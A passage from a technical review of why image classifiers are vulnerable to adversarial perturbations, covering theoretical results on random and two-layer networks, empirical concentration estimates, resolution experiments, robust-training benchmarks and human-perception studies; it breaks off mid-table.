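Suppose an input has d numbers, or channels, at each position, and the same rotation acts on those d numbers at every position. The first layer's random weights have the same distribution in every direction, so the rotation does not change the distribution of a random network's output. Giving one fixed input to a random network is therefore equivalent to giving a randomly rotated input to a fixed network. If the fixed network gives each answer on a substantial fraction of rotations, an isoperimetric inequality implies that nearly every rotation is close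 to rotations that produce each answer. This argument again uses concentration of measure, but the concentration comes from the random weights, so it needs no assumption about the data.

For activation functions such as tanh, which reverse sign when their input does, each answer covers exactly half of the rotations if d is even. The bound then implies that, for 99% of networks of any depth, a change of at most 13/√(d − 2) times the input's length is enough to change the answer. The proof for ReLU networks is longer and requires a fixed depth. However, d is only the number of channels at one position, which is three for a colour photograph, so the bound is useless for a network that takes in raw pixels one position at a time. Daniely gives no method for finding the change.

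Daniely and Mehalel filled both gaps under stricter assumptions. They proved that, with probability at least 95%, a single gradient step flips the network's answer, and that for typical inputs the step's length relative to the input shrinks as one over the square root of the *total* number of coordinates. Their method splits each convolution into separate frequencies, small enough for standard results on random matrices to apply. The theorem covers networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It also requires that the number of channels not rise much from layer to layer. Image networks usually break this last condition in their first layer, which goes from three channels to dozens.

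### Lazy training

Gradient descent can fit a wide enough network to its training labels while every unit stays near its random starting weights, since tiny changes to the many units add up. Theorists call this lazy training and have studied it heavily because a network in this regime is simple enough for them to prove that it learns.

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues) defines the lazy regime for two-layer ReLU networks with m hidden units as training in which each unit's weight vector ends within C/√m of its starting value, where C is a constant. The inputs have length 1, and each weight vector starts with a length of about √d, where d is the input dimension.

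Within these limits, training can change the output for any input by at most C, because each of the m units contributes a change of at most C/√m and the network divides the sum by √m. That is enough to change many labels, since the outputs start at around 1. But the input gradient starts at a length of about √(d/2), which is 39 for a 32×32 colour image, and training in the lazy regime can remove only a small part of it. One gradient step of length about 1/√d therefore still flips the answer.

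The theorem covers every network in the lazy regime at once. For any distribution of unit-length inputs, all of these networks probably have an error rate of at least 90% under attack. No training method that stays in the regime can avoid this, including adversarial training. An earlier analysis of adversarial training by Gao and co-workers assumed that a robust network exists close to the starting weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be wrong, though the two settings differ slightly.

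The theorem requires very high-dimensional inputs. The width m must be at least d^2.4, which is about 230 million units for a 32×32 colour image, and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24), which is about 960 times the constant for the same image. If that constant is 1, no width satisfies both conditions until the inputs have about 3 million coordinates. Experiments support the result at ordinary sizes, where the robust accuracy of two-layer networks dropped sharply at a perturbation budget of around 1/√d. Robust accuracy rose when Wang and colleagues let the weights move further from their starting values, so the result may not hold for networks whose weights move far.

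### The margin that gradient flow maximises

When weights do travel far, robustness depends on which of the many possible solutions they reach. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied this for two-layer ReLU networks and gradient flow. Earlier work had shown what happens once such a network fits all its training labels. The weights keep growing, and their direction converges towards a candidate solution of a particular problem: find the smallest weights that give every training point an output of at least 1 with the correct sign. (A "candidate" meets the standard first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be one.)

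For a linear classifier, the smallest such weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the data. Vardi and colleagues show with an example that this can fail when a network has a hidden layer. Their example has d training points, one on each axis at distance √d from the origin, with half labeled positive and half negative. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per point, give identical outputs on these points.

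- In the first network, the unit for point xᵢ has weights 2xᵢ/d and a bias of −1. It responds only near its own point, and no change shorter than √d/2 can flip an answer. For d = 3,072 that distance is 28.
- In the second, the unit has weights xᵢ/d and no bias. Its weights are half as large, so the margin problem favours it. But each training point now sits exactly at the threshold of every other unit. An attacker can move a positive point slightly towards all the negative points at once and switch on d/2 units. Together they contribute −2, which outweighs the original +1. The change has length 2.8 in any number of dimensions.

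The general theorem covers every candidate solution for networks of any width. If the training points are nearly perpendicular and neither class is rare, a change of length about √(d/m) flips the network's answer on all m training points. For negative points, the direction of the change is the sum of the positive points minus the sum of the negative points. For positive points, it is the opposite. The direction therefore depends only on the training data, which would explain why one change can fool a network on many images and also fool other networks.

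The theorem allows at most about d/3 training points, and only if they are exactly perpendicular. For 32×32 colour images the limit is 1,024 points, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Random points are not exactly perpendicular, so the limit falls to roughly √d and the change needed to flip a label grows to about d^¼. Vardi and colleagues relaxed the condition to apply only to points with an output of exactly ±1, and in their experiments the same change flipped almost all labels in much larger datasets. The proof still covers only training points, and it describes what the weights tend towards with unlimited training time.

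*Feature Averaging* analyses gradient descent step by step, so its result doesn't assume unlimited training time. The data form k clusters whose centres are perpendicular and √d from the origin, and each of the two classes contains several clusters. When training starts from small weights, every hidden unit learns roughly the average of the cluster centres in one class. Input changes of about √(d/k) are then enough to fool the network, although another two-layer network could withstand changes of about √d. If the training labels identify each point's cluster instead of only its class, the same kind of network learns the clusters separately and reaches the best possible robustness. The inputs and their dimension are the same in both cases, so the vulnerability here comes from combining gradient descent with labels that give only the class.

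### Directions that training never touches

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found a different cause. Suppose all the data lie in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ of the d directions unused. Each gradient step changes a first-layer weight vector by a combination of training inputs. Those inputs have no component in the unused directions, so the weights in those directions keep their random initial values throughout training, however many examples the network sees.

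The leftover weights keep the input gradient large. With the starting weights used in the core calculation, its length in the unused directions is, with high probability, at least

√(½ × share of units active × ℓ/d).

In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. If the images lay exactly in those directions and half the units were active, the gradient's component perpendicular to them would have a length of at least 0.48, compared with a typical length of 0.71 for the full gradient before training. An attacker who follows this component moves the image away from the data of both classes, so the label should not change. This gives a concrete mechanism for Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's argument about codimension.

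A large gradient alone doesn't prove that a nearby error exists, so Melamed and colleagues proved separately that one does. They constructed a single direction such that moving along it flips the network's answer for any point in the subspace, including points outside the training set. This theorem is much weaker at realistic sizes. With 2,856 unused directions out of 3,072, it covers only networks with at most eight hidden units. If a quarter of the units are active and favour the other label, the change guaranteed to flip the answer is up to 47 times the network's output. For an output of 1, that is nearly the length of the image.

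The leftover gradient shrinks to at most 1/√d if the weights start with variance about 1/d² instead of 1/d, or if training uses enough weight decay to shrink the unused weights. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, using MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. PGD then needed larger changes to fool the network, both when restricted to the unused directions and when unrestricted. Attacks confined to the data's subspace became barely harder, so smaller starting weights address only one source of vulnerability.

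### Dimension or the training procedure

In a random network, the attacker's factor of √d comes from high dimension, but only because the gradient is not yet aligned with the inputs. Training can create that alignment, and the lazy-training theorem describes what happens when training barely moves the weights. The results on gradient flow implicate training more directly, since robust networks exist for the same data in the same number of dimensions. Melamed and colleagues' bound includes both causes. The data determines the share of unused directions, and the initialisation determines the size of the leftover weights, which an engineer can reduce without changing the data.

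It is uncertain how far these proofs explain adversarial inputs in practical image classifiers. All the proofs about trained networks concern two-layer networks, and they assume either that the data are perpendicular points, tidy clusters or flat subspaces, or that the weights stay close to their initial values. Melamed and colleagues leave open whether their argument extends to curved surfaces, which model photographs more realistically. *Feature Averaging* follows weights far from their initial values, but only on artificial clusters. None of these theorems guarantees that a deep network trained to classify photographs has errors close to the images it classifies correctly.

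## Measurements on real images

Nobody can write down how photographs are spread through the space of possible images, so researchers have to use samples to test the assumptions of the concentration theorems.

### Searching for error sets that barely grow

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for a set that contains at least as large a share of the images as a good classifier gets wrong, say 5%, and that grows as little as possible when expanded to include every point within the perturbation budget. If some set hardly grows, concentration doesn't rule out a robust classifier.

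An exact search would need the true distribution and would have to try every possible set. Mahloujifar and colleagues instead used sample images and tried only simple shapes. For l2 budgets, the error set was a collection of balls. For l∞ budgets, it was everything outside a collection of boxes. To place the boxes, the algorithm found dense regions of the data by measuring each image's distance to its 50th nearest neighbour, grouped the images there into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. An error set that lies away from the dense regions takes in few images when it expands. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true value if the number of shapes and the number of images grow together at suitable rates.

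They then compared the sets they had found with some of the best defences of the time. These were the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and co-workers for l∞ changes and a model by Schott and co-workers for l2 changes.

| Data and budget | Defence: error rate before and under attack | Error set: share of images before and after expansion |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l∞ of 0.3 | 1.2%, 10.7% | 1.35%, 8.3% |
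| MNIST, l2 of 1.5 | 1.0%, 20% | 1.1%, 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ of 8/255 | 12.7%, 53.0% | 14.2%, 29.2% |

Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is "not the sole reason" existing classifiers are vulnerable. The defence seemed to be near its limit only on MNIST with the l∞ budget.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) eliminated even that exception with a better search. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, they replaced the boxes with half-spaces. An image's l∞ distance from a half-space is its score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, as for any linear classifier, so they could calculate the growth on a set of images exactly. Their algorithm tries directions in which the images vary a lot and the sum of the absolute weights is small.

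Both methods were checked on Gaussian data with 784 coordinates, where the right answer is known. When the l∞ budget is one standard deviation, a set holding 5% of the data must grow to at least 26.0%. The half-space search found a set that grew to 26.4%, while the best set from the box search grew to 89.8%. The box search therefore greatly overestimated how concentrated these data are.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the half-space search found a set that grew from 5.2% of the images to only 6.3%. The box search had reached 18.1% from a similar start. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, a set grew from 1.25% to 1.75%. A network that fails on 10.7% of digits under attack is therefore far from the limit. To see how such sets can exist, suppose a classifier is wrong only on the brightest 5% of photographs. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise a picture's average brightness by at most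 about 3% of the full range, so only pictures that are already almost that bright are at risk.

Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not an important cause of vulnerability on these benchmarks. Their evidence is strong, because a single slow-growing set is enough to show that concentration doesn't force errors to be near every image. But this set doesn't come from a trained classifier. Building a classifier with exactly that error set would require the right answer for every other image, including all the slightly altered ones, and no known training method provides that.

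### Errors where people disagree

The errors of real classifiers are not selected for robustness. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, illustrated this with two Gaussian clusters, one for each class. The slowest-growing error set lies at the end of one cluster farthest from the other class, where any sensible classifier makes no mistakes. Trained classifiers are more likely to make mistakes where the classes meet.

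To restrict the search to more realistic errors, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, which records how several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They gave each image a score for label uncertainty:

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (share who chose the most popular other label).

The score is 0 if everyone chose the official label, 1 if another label was equally popular, and 2 if everyone chose the same other label. It averages below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust models misclassify.

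Zhang and Evans estimated the best possible robust accuracy at 8/255 for classifiers with an ordinary error rate of about 8%. Their estimate fell from 90% to 82% when they required the error set to have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. The best model of the time reached 66%. The 82% figure comes from a search over unions of small cubes, so a better search could raise it but not lower it, although they describe it as the most one can hope for.

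They also suggest that ambiguous images may explain vulnerability more fundamentally than concentration does, but their data limit this explanation. One robust classifier failed under attack on 40.5% of the test images, while fewer than 20% of the images have a score above 0.1. So at least half of its failures were on images whose labels people hardly disputed.

### Predicting the nearest error from random noise

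The networks' errors in random noise are a better guide to where their adversarial inputs lie. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford and co-workers considered noisy copies of a single image, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Suppose the network misclassifies a share μ of these copies. If its error set near the image is a half-space, the l2 distance from the image to the nearest error is

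d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

The formula works because only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image, whatever the number of dimensions n. A typical noisy copy is σ√n away, which is 5.5 for a 32×32 colour image and 39 for a 224×224 one, or about 24 and 167 times farther than the nearest error.

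To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They did this for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some of them trained with added noise and one trained adversarially. Most of the distances were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors further away than predicted.

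The formula fits individual images less closely. Noise with σ = 0.08 made an ImageNet network label a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest "poodle", and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. A CIFAR-10 image was mislabeled "frog" in 0.21% of noisy copies at σ = 0.04. For this image the formula gives 0.11, although the paper prints 0.081, and the attack found an error at 0.159.

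Ford and colleagues also applied the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to the noisy copies. When they attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each image, the median distance to an error was close to the maximum the inequality allows, which occurs when the errors fill a half-space. Here the theorem needs no assumption about photographs, because the experimenters add the Gaussian noise themselves. However, it covers only the noisy copies, so a classifier could still be robust around the clean image at their centre. Mądry and co-workers' MNIST network, for example, resists small changes but does no better in noise.

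If a network makes errors in noise, these results make nearby adversarial inputs unsurprising, but they don't explain why it makes those errors. Training on noisy images isn't enough to remove them. One CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images. Measuring accuracy in noise is also an easy way to check a proposed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that only hid the gradient from attackers, and none improved accuracy in noise.

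### The same pictures at four resolutions

These experiments don't isolate the effect of dimension, because datasets of different sizes usually contain different pictures. Shafahi and colleagues showed how much the pictures matter by comparing CIFAR-10 (3,072 coordinates) with MNIST digits enlarged to 56×56 (3,136 coordinates). Both have ten classes, but networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attributed at least part of the difference to the limits that the data impose on every classifier, since CIFAR-10 images are more varied and less tightly packed than digits. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the limits measured by Mahloujifar and colleagues, who found a CIFAR-10 error set that grew only from 5.1% to 6.6% under l2 changes of almost 1.

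Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead used the same pictures at different sizes. They shrank the images in three datasets to 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400 pixels, or from 12,288 to 480,000 coordinates. One dataset has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and another has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes. The third has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

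The experiment used four kinds of network for each dataset and size. Three were standard image classifiers already trained on ImageNet (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50). The fourth put a small new classifier on top of CLIP, an OpenAI image encoder whose weights stayed fixed. Each kind came in four versions: an ordinary one, one with adversarial training, one that compressed its inputs as JPEGs and one that removed noise from them. Across all datasets and sizes, this gave 192 networks, each trained and attacked at a single resolution.

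### How localized the classes are

Before attacking the networks, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether the image classes are localized, the condition that Pal and colleagues had proved necessary for a robust classifier. They drew a box around all the images of a class, with its sides along the directions in which those images vary (the principal components). If the box has volume V in n dimensions, the localization estimate is

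λ = −(ln V)/n.

The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is then e^(−λ). If λ stays above some positive number as n grows, the volume shrinks exponentially.

| Dataset | Average class, 32×32 | Average class, 96×96 | Whole dataset, 32×32 | Whole dataset, 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| Image generators | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

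For the seeds, the typical side falls from 0.45 at 32×32 to 0.05 at 96×96. Most of this localization is common to the whole dataset. This makes sense because neighbouring pixels are more alike at higher resolution, so each increase adds many directions in which no picture varies much.

The exact figures are not very reliable. A box around fewer images than there are dimensions has zero volume, and a seed class has only 300 photographs, while a 96×96 colour image has 27,648 coordinates. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made 100 altered copies of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. So in many directions, the width of the box may reflect these edits more than the variety of seeds.

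Sample size also affects the measurement. A class has about ten images per dimension at 32×32 but barely more than one at 96×96, and a sample that small looks flatter than the distribution it came from. For Gaussian data with no structure, this effect would raise λ by about 0.4. That is too little to explain most of the 2.1 rise observed for seeds, but the altered copies are not independent, which could make the distortion larger.

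The conclusion about the cube theorem would survive large errors in λ. For a class that fits in a box of volume V, the theorem's density bound U is at least 1/V, or e^(λn). Let γ be the mean squared error, the average squared change per coordinate. The theorem's guarantee is then at most

1 − e^(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ)),

which is informative only if γ is greater than about λ/π. With λ = 0.80, that means changing a typical coordinate by half its full range. With λ = 2.91 it means 96% of the range, which would turn almost any picture into something else. The attacks in these experiments mostly needed a γ between one in a million and one in ten thousand. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about them.

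Localization alone doesn't show that the tasks have robust classifiers, and the study didn't measure how well separated the classes are.

### Smaller changes per pixel, but longer ones in total

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked every network with a version of PGD that had no effective limit on perturbation size and stopped at the first wrong label. For each network, they recorded the mean squared error needed to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This error fell as resolution rose on all three datasets, which they call a curse of dimensionality. For the most robust network at each size, it was 15 times smaller at 400×400 than at 64×64 for seeds, 6 times smaller for food and more than 20 times smaller for the image generators.

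Mean squared error is an average over coordinates, however, and the larger images have 39 times as many coordinates. A change with mean squared error γ over n coordinates has l2 length √(nγ). For the ordinary CLIP-based network on seeds, γ fell tenfold, from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷. But the l2 distance the attacker had to move the image about doubled, from √(12,288 × 1.74 × 10⁻⁶) = 0.146 to √(480,000 × 1.73 × 10⁻⁷) = 0.288.

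The table gives both measures for several networks. The typical change per coordinate is √γ, in steps of 1/255.

| Task and network | Typical change at 64×64, in steps | At 400×400 | l2 length at 64×64 | At 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, ordinary CLIP-based | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Seeds, most robust at each size | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food, most robust at each size | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
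| Generators, most robust at each size | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Generators, ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

When resolution rises from 64×64 to 400×400, the l2 length stays constant only if the mean squared error falls 39-fold. Over that range, the l2 length needed for 90% success rose in 40 of the 48 combinations of task, architecture and defence across the three datasets, stayed the same in one and fell in seven. All seven were MobileNet or ResNet-50 networks on the generator task.

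So attacks get easier with dimension when measured per pixel, but for most of these networks they don't when measured by absolute l2 distance. The per-pixel measure is more relevant to whether a person would notice the change when both versions are displayed at the same size. If the larger images were only enlarged copies, the change per pixel that defeats every classifier would stay the same and its l2 length would grow 6.25-fold. These networks did worse than that, but most did better than the constant l2 length implied by the √n argument for networks with random weights.

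The generator task may be the exception because its cues are faint. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension does more harm when a classifier relies on weak cues. Shrinking an image could also remove the fine traces a generator leaves, so the networks for different image sizes may rely on different cues.

The CLIP-based networks are a poor test of input dimension because the software resizes every picture to 224×224 before CLIP processes it, so the encoder always receives 150,528 numbers. Between 256×256 and 400×400, the mean squared error for the ordinary CLIP-based network on seeds halved even though the encoder's input stayed the same size, and the l2 length rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. The conversions to l2 length assume that the researchers measured the change on the picture before resizing. If they measured it afterwards, n is the same at every resolution, and the l2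 length for this network falls from 0.51 to 0.16 between the smallest and largest pictures.

Two features of the attacks make the results less conclusive. Some of the changes average less than half a brightness step, so saving the altered picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would round much of the change away. The adversarial training also used images that had only just crossed the decision boundary, instead of images with the most damaging change possible within a fixed size limit. Stronger training might have altered the trend, as it did when Simon-Gabriel and co-workers trained networks on enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

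### The cost of choosing the wrong label

An attacker may want a particular wrong label and not just any wrong one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case. If the classifier's region for the chosen label fills at least a share V₀ of the cube, the attacker's l2 budget has to grow by only about

√(ln(1/V₀)/π).

For a region that fills a thousandth of the cube, this is 1.5 in any number of dimensions, which becomes negligible compared with a budget that grows as √n. The theorem still assumes a bounded class density, so the localization estimates undermine it as they do the original. It also assumes that no label's share of the cube shrinks towards zero as n grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues think this is reasonable because the regions together fill the cube, but most images in the cube look like static, and a network could give nearly all of them the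 same label.

For the most robust networks, choosing the target label multiplied the mean squared error, averaged over target labels, by 2.2 to 3.9, which is a factor of 1.5 to 2 in l2 length. Even the hardest label to reach required at most about 2.5 times the length. The extra mean squared error shrank as the images grew, as expected from the theorem, but the extra l2 length shrank only for seeds, from 2.7 to 2.3. It rose from 1.7 to 3.2 for food and from 0.8 to 1.2 for the image generators.

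## Robustly trained networks and human vision

Prescott and colleagues' half-space search showed that concentration of measure does not rule out a CIFAR-10 classifier that stays correct on about 94% of images under l∞ changes of 8/255, though nobody has trained one. A single robust classifier of any kind would refute strict inevitability for its data and perturbation budget. Human vision is the obvious candidate, since people don't notice the changes that fool ordinary networks. Networks trained on attacked images are another, and researchers can attack those directly.

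### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training looks for the weights that solve Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem. It uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used a typical procedure, in which each round takes ten PGD steps of 2/255 on the images, within a budget of 8/255, and then one ordinary step on the weights. Each round takes about nine times as much computation as a round of normal training.

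Their recipe minimises a compromise called TRADES instead of the plain loss on attacked images:

loss(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ within budget of [disagreement between f(x) and f(x′)]

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises answers that an attacker can shift, and β (here 5) sets the weight of this penalty.

### The best scores so far

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone reports one. It excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop when classifying an input, and those with zero gradients, because such defences often only make attacks harder to carry out without making the classifier more robust.

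The best CIFAR-10 score rose from 59.5% for a 2019 network to 65.9% in 2020, 71.1% in 2023 and 73.7% in 2024, and has not risen since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no model in the ranking newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network in first place. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported higher scores, 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, but RobustBench lists those two networks at 73.10% and 58.92%.

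The model with the highest ImageNet score is not in the ranking. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a large vision transformer called ViT-g on web-scale data and beat the previous l∞ record by 11.4 points. To save compute, they showed it most of its images (5.12 billion) at only 84×84 pixels.

| Data and budget | Network | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
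|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ of 8/255 | Ordinary | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ of 8/255 | Best in RobustBench | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 of 0.5 | Best in RobustBench | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ of 8/255 | Best in RobustBench | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, l∞ of 4/255 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.5% | 0% |
| ImageNet, l∞ of 4/255 | Best in RobustBench | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, l∞ of 4/255 | Wang and colleagues' ViT-g | 83.9% | 71.0% |

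These scores are upper bounds, since none of them is certified. They are still strong evidence against strict inevitability at these budgets. For nearly three quarters of CIFAR-10 test images, several different attacks can't find an error in a robustly trained network, though they find one every time in an ordinary network that takes images of the same dimension.

Robust training lowers accuracy. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design and found an average loss of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 under l∞ training, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. Those averages include models from as far back as 2018, and the best recent CIFAR-10 networks lose much less.

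### Robust, or only hard to attack

A high score under PGD alone is much weaker evidence. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. Half the time, the network drew a label from its own probabilities, and the other half it drew one uniformly at random. It received a reward of 1 if the label was right. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 56% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5% after normal training.

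Real robustness at this level would be very surprising, because the PGD budget was an l2 length of 7, which is 14 times the budget at which the best network in RobustBench scores 85%. The results of the other attacks explain the apparent robustness.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Normal training | Reinforcement learning | Normal plus adversarial training | Reinforcement learning plus adversarial training |
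|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| A gradient attack from AutoAttack | 15.4% | 16.7% | 24.9% | 36.3% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Images built to fool the normally trained network | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |

(The budgets evidently differ between rows, because the normally trained network does better under AutoAttack than under PGD. Only comparisons within a row mean much.)

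Plain reinforcement learning gives almost no protection against attacks other than PGD. The nearby errors are still there, and an attacker can find them without gradients or by using adversarial inputs made for another network. PGD fails because the gradient keeps changing direction. The cosine between successive gradients was about 0.8 in the normally trained network, so the attack kept moving in roughly the same direction. In the network trained with reinforcement learning, the cosine was about −0.2, and the gradients were only about a sixth as long. This is gradient masking, and Zou and colleagues conclude that the adversarial regions persist.

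In the last column, the advantage of combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training persists under the gradient-free attack and on the borrowed images, so some of it is probably real. But the adversarial training was mild, using one-step attacks with a budget of 3/255, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning would add anything to stronger adversarial training.

### What more computing power would buy

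Bartoldson and colleagues asked why CIFAR-10, a small and old dataset, was still unsolved. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, which came from generators of varying quality. They then fitted the loss under attack with a formula borrowed from research on language models:

loss = A/P^α + B/M^β + E

P is the number of parameters, M is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The fit showed that earlier record holders were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A network less than a third the size of the previous best, with the same training budget, beat it by about a point.

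In the long-range forecast, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect synthetic data, and getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their best network needed. The details deserve little trust because the forecast extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude, and it covers only one family of networks. Wang and colleagues' gain on ImageNet, with a different architecture and far more varied data, suggests that other designs might scale better. The CIFAR-10 record hasn't moved since 2024, so nobody has seriously tested the forecast.

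To investigate why accuracy would stop at 90% rather than 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, try to label the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would have labeled the other 7,371 images correctly, people's average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

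An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one who was confident, still gave it the original label. 727 images were invalid. Some of them no longer showed anything clearly. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers agreed on the same wrong label, because the attack had turned, for example, a horse into a passable picture of something else. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

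So roughly 7% of the test set becomes invalid under attack, and about 19% consists of images that people can still recognize but the network can't. The second figure is the better measure of the remaining gap. Both figures are rough because the labellers were few and mostly authors of the paper, and the failures include many pictures that were hard to begin with. The close match between the human score and the forecast may also be partly luck.

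### Changes that fool people too

The attacks in that study were designed to fool a network, not people. Nobody can compute an input gradient through a human brain, so the lack of known adversarial inputs for people is weak evidence that there are none. But if a robust network has learned something close to human categories, a change designed to fool the network might also fool a person.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024), a review of the evidence on robust training, describes an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They adversarially trained networks on 224×224 photographs with l2 budgets of 1, 3 or 10, then attacked those networks with budgets of up to 30. People saw the resulting pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, and the changes altered what they reported seeing. Random changes of length 30 had no effect on them. The researchers called these short routes between categories "wormholes".

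An l2 length of 30 is small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, about 130, but large for an adversarial attack. Spread evenly, a change of that length shifts each value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. The longest change that RobustBench allows on an image with the same number of values, with every value moved by 4/255, has a length of only 6.1. The experiment therefore shows that well-chosen changes much shorter than the distance between pictures can alter human judgement, but it doesn't show that the faint changes that fool ordinary networks can do so.

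Viewing time also matters. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which pictures made using ordinary networks fooled people only under time pressure. They note that extra time may not help with pictures made using robust networks, because those pictures have really changed.

Whether this counts as human error depends on the definition. If the true label is whatever people say they see, people have no adversarial inputs under the error-region definition but many under the corrupted-instance definition. How to score a network also depends on this choice. At l2 length 30, a network that keeps the original label on every "wormhole" picture disagrees with people, and training it to do so would make it less like human vision.

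It is hard to choose the right perturbation budget because it should stop short of changing the picture's meaning, and the distance at which that happens differs by direction. Random noise can exceed an l2 length of 30 without harm, while some CIFAR-10 images change meaning within an l∞ limit of 8/255, which is an l2 length of at most 1.74. Any single radius will therefore be too generous for some changes and too strict for others. Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks that must keep the picture valid, and meanwhile propose that people remove invalid images from the test. This matters for strict inevitability because requiring 100% accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 sets a standard that human vision doesn't meet either.

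### The inputs that a network is sure about

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation of why robust networks still fall short. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They claim that this set has vastly more dimensions than the set of natural images of that class, fills most of the input space, and therefore comes close to every image.

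To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of, say, "cat", clipping pixel values to the allowed range after each step. They stop as soon as the confidence passes 0.9. From up to a million such samples they estimate dimension in two ways. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²),

where the λs are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. It equals n if the samples vary equally in every direction, and 1 if they vary in only one. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension rises. In high dimension this method gives only a lower bound.

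| CIFAR-10 inputs | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
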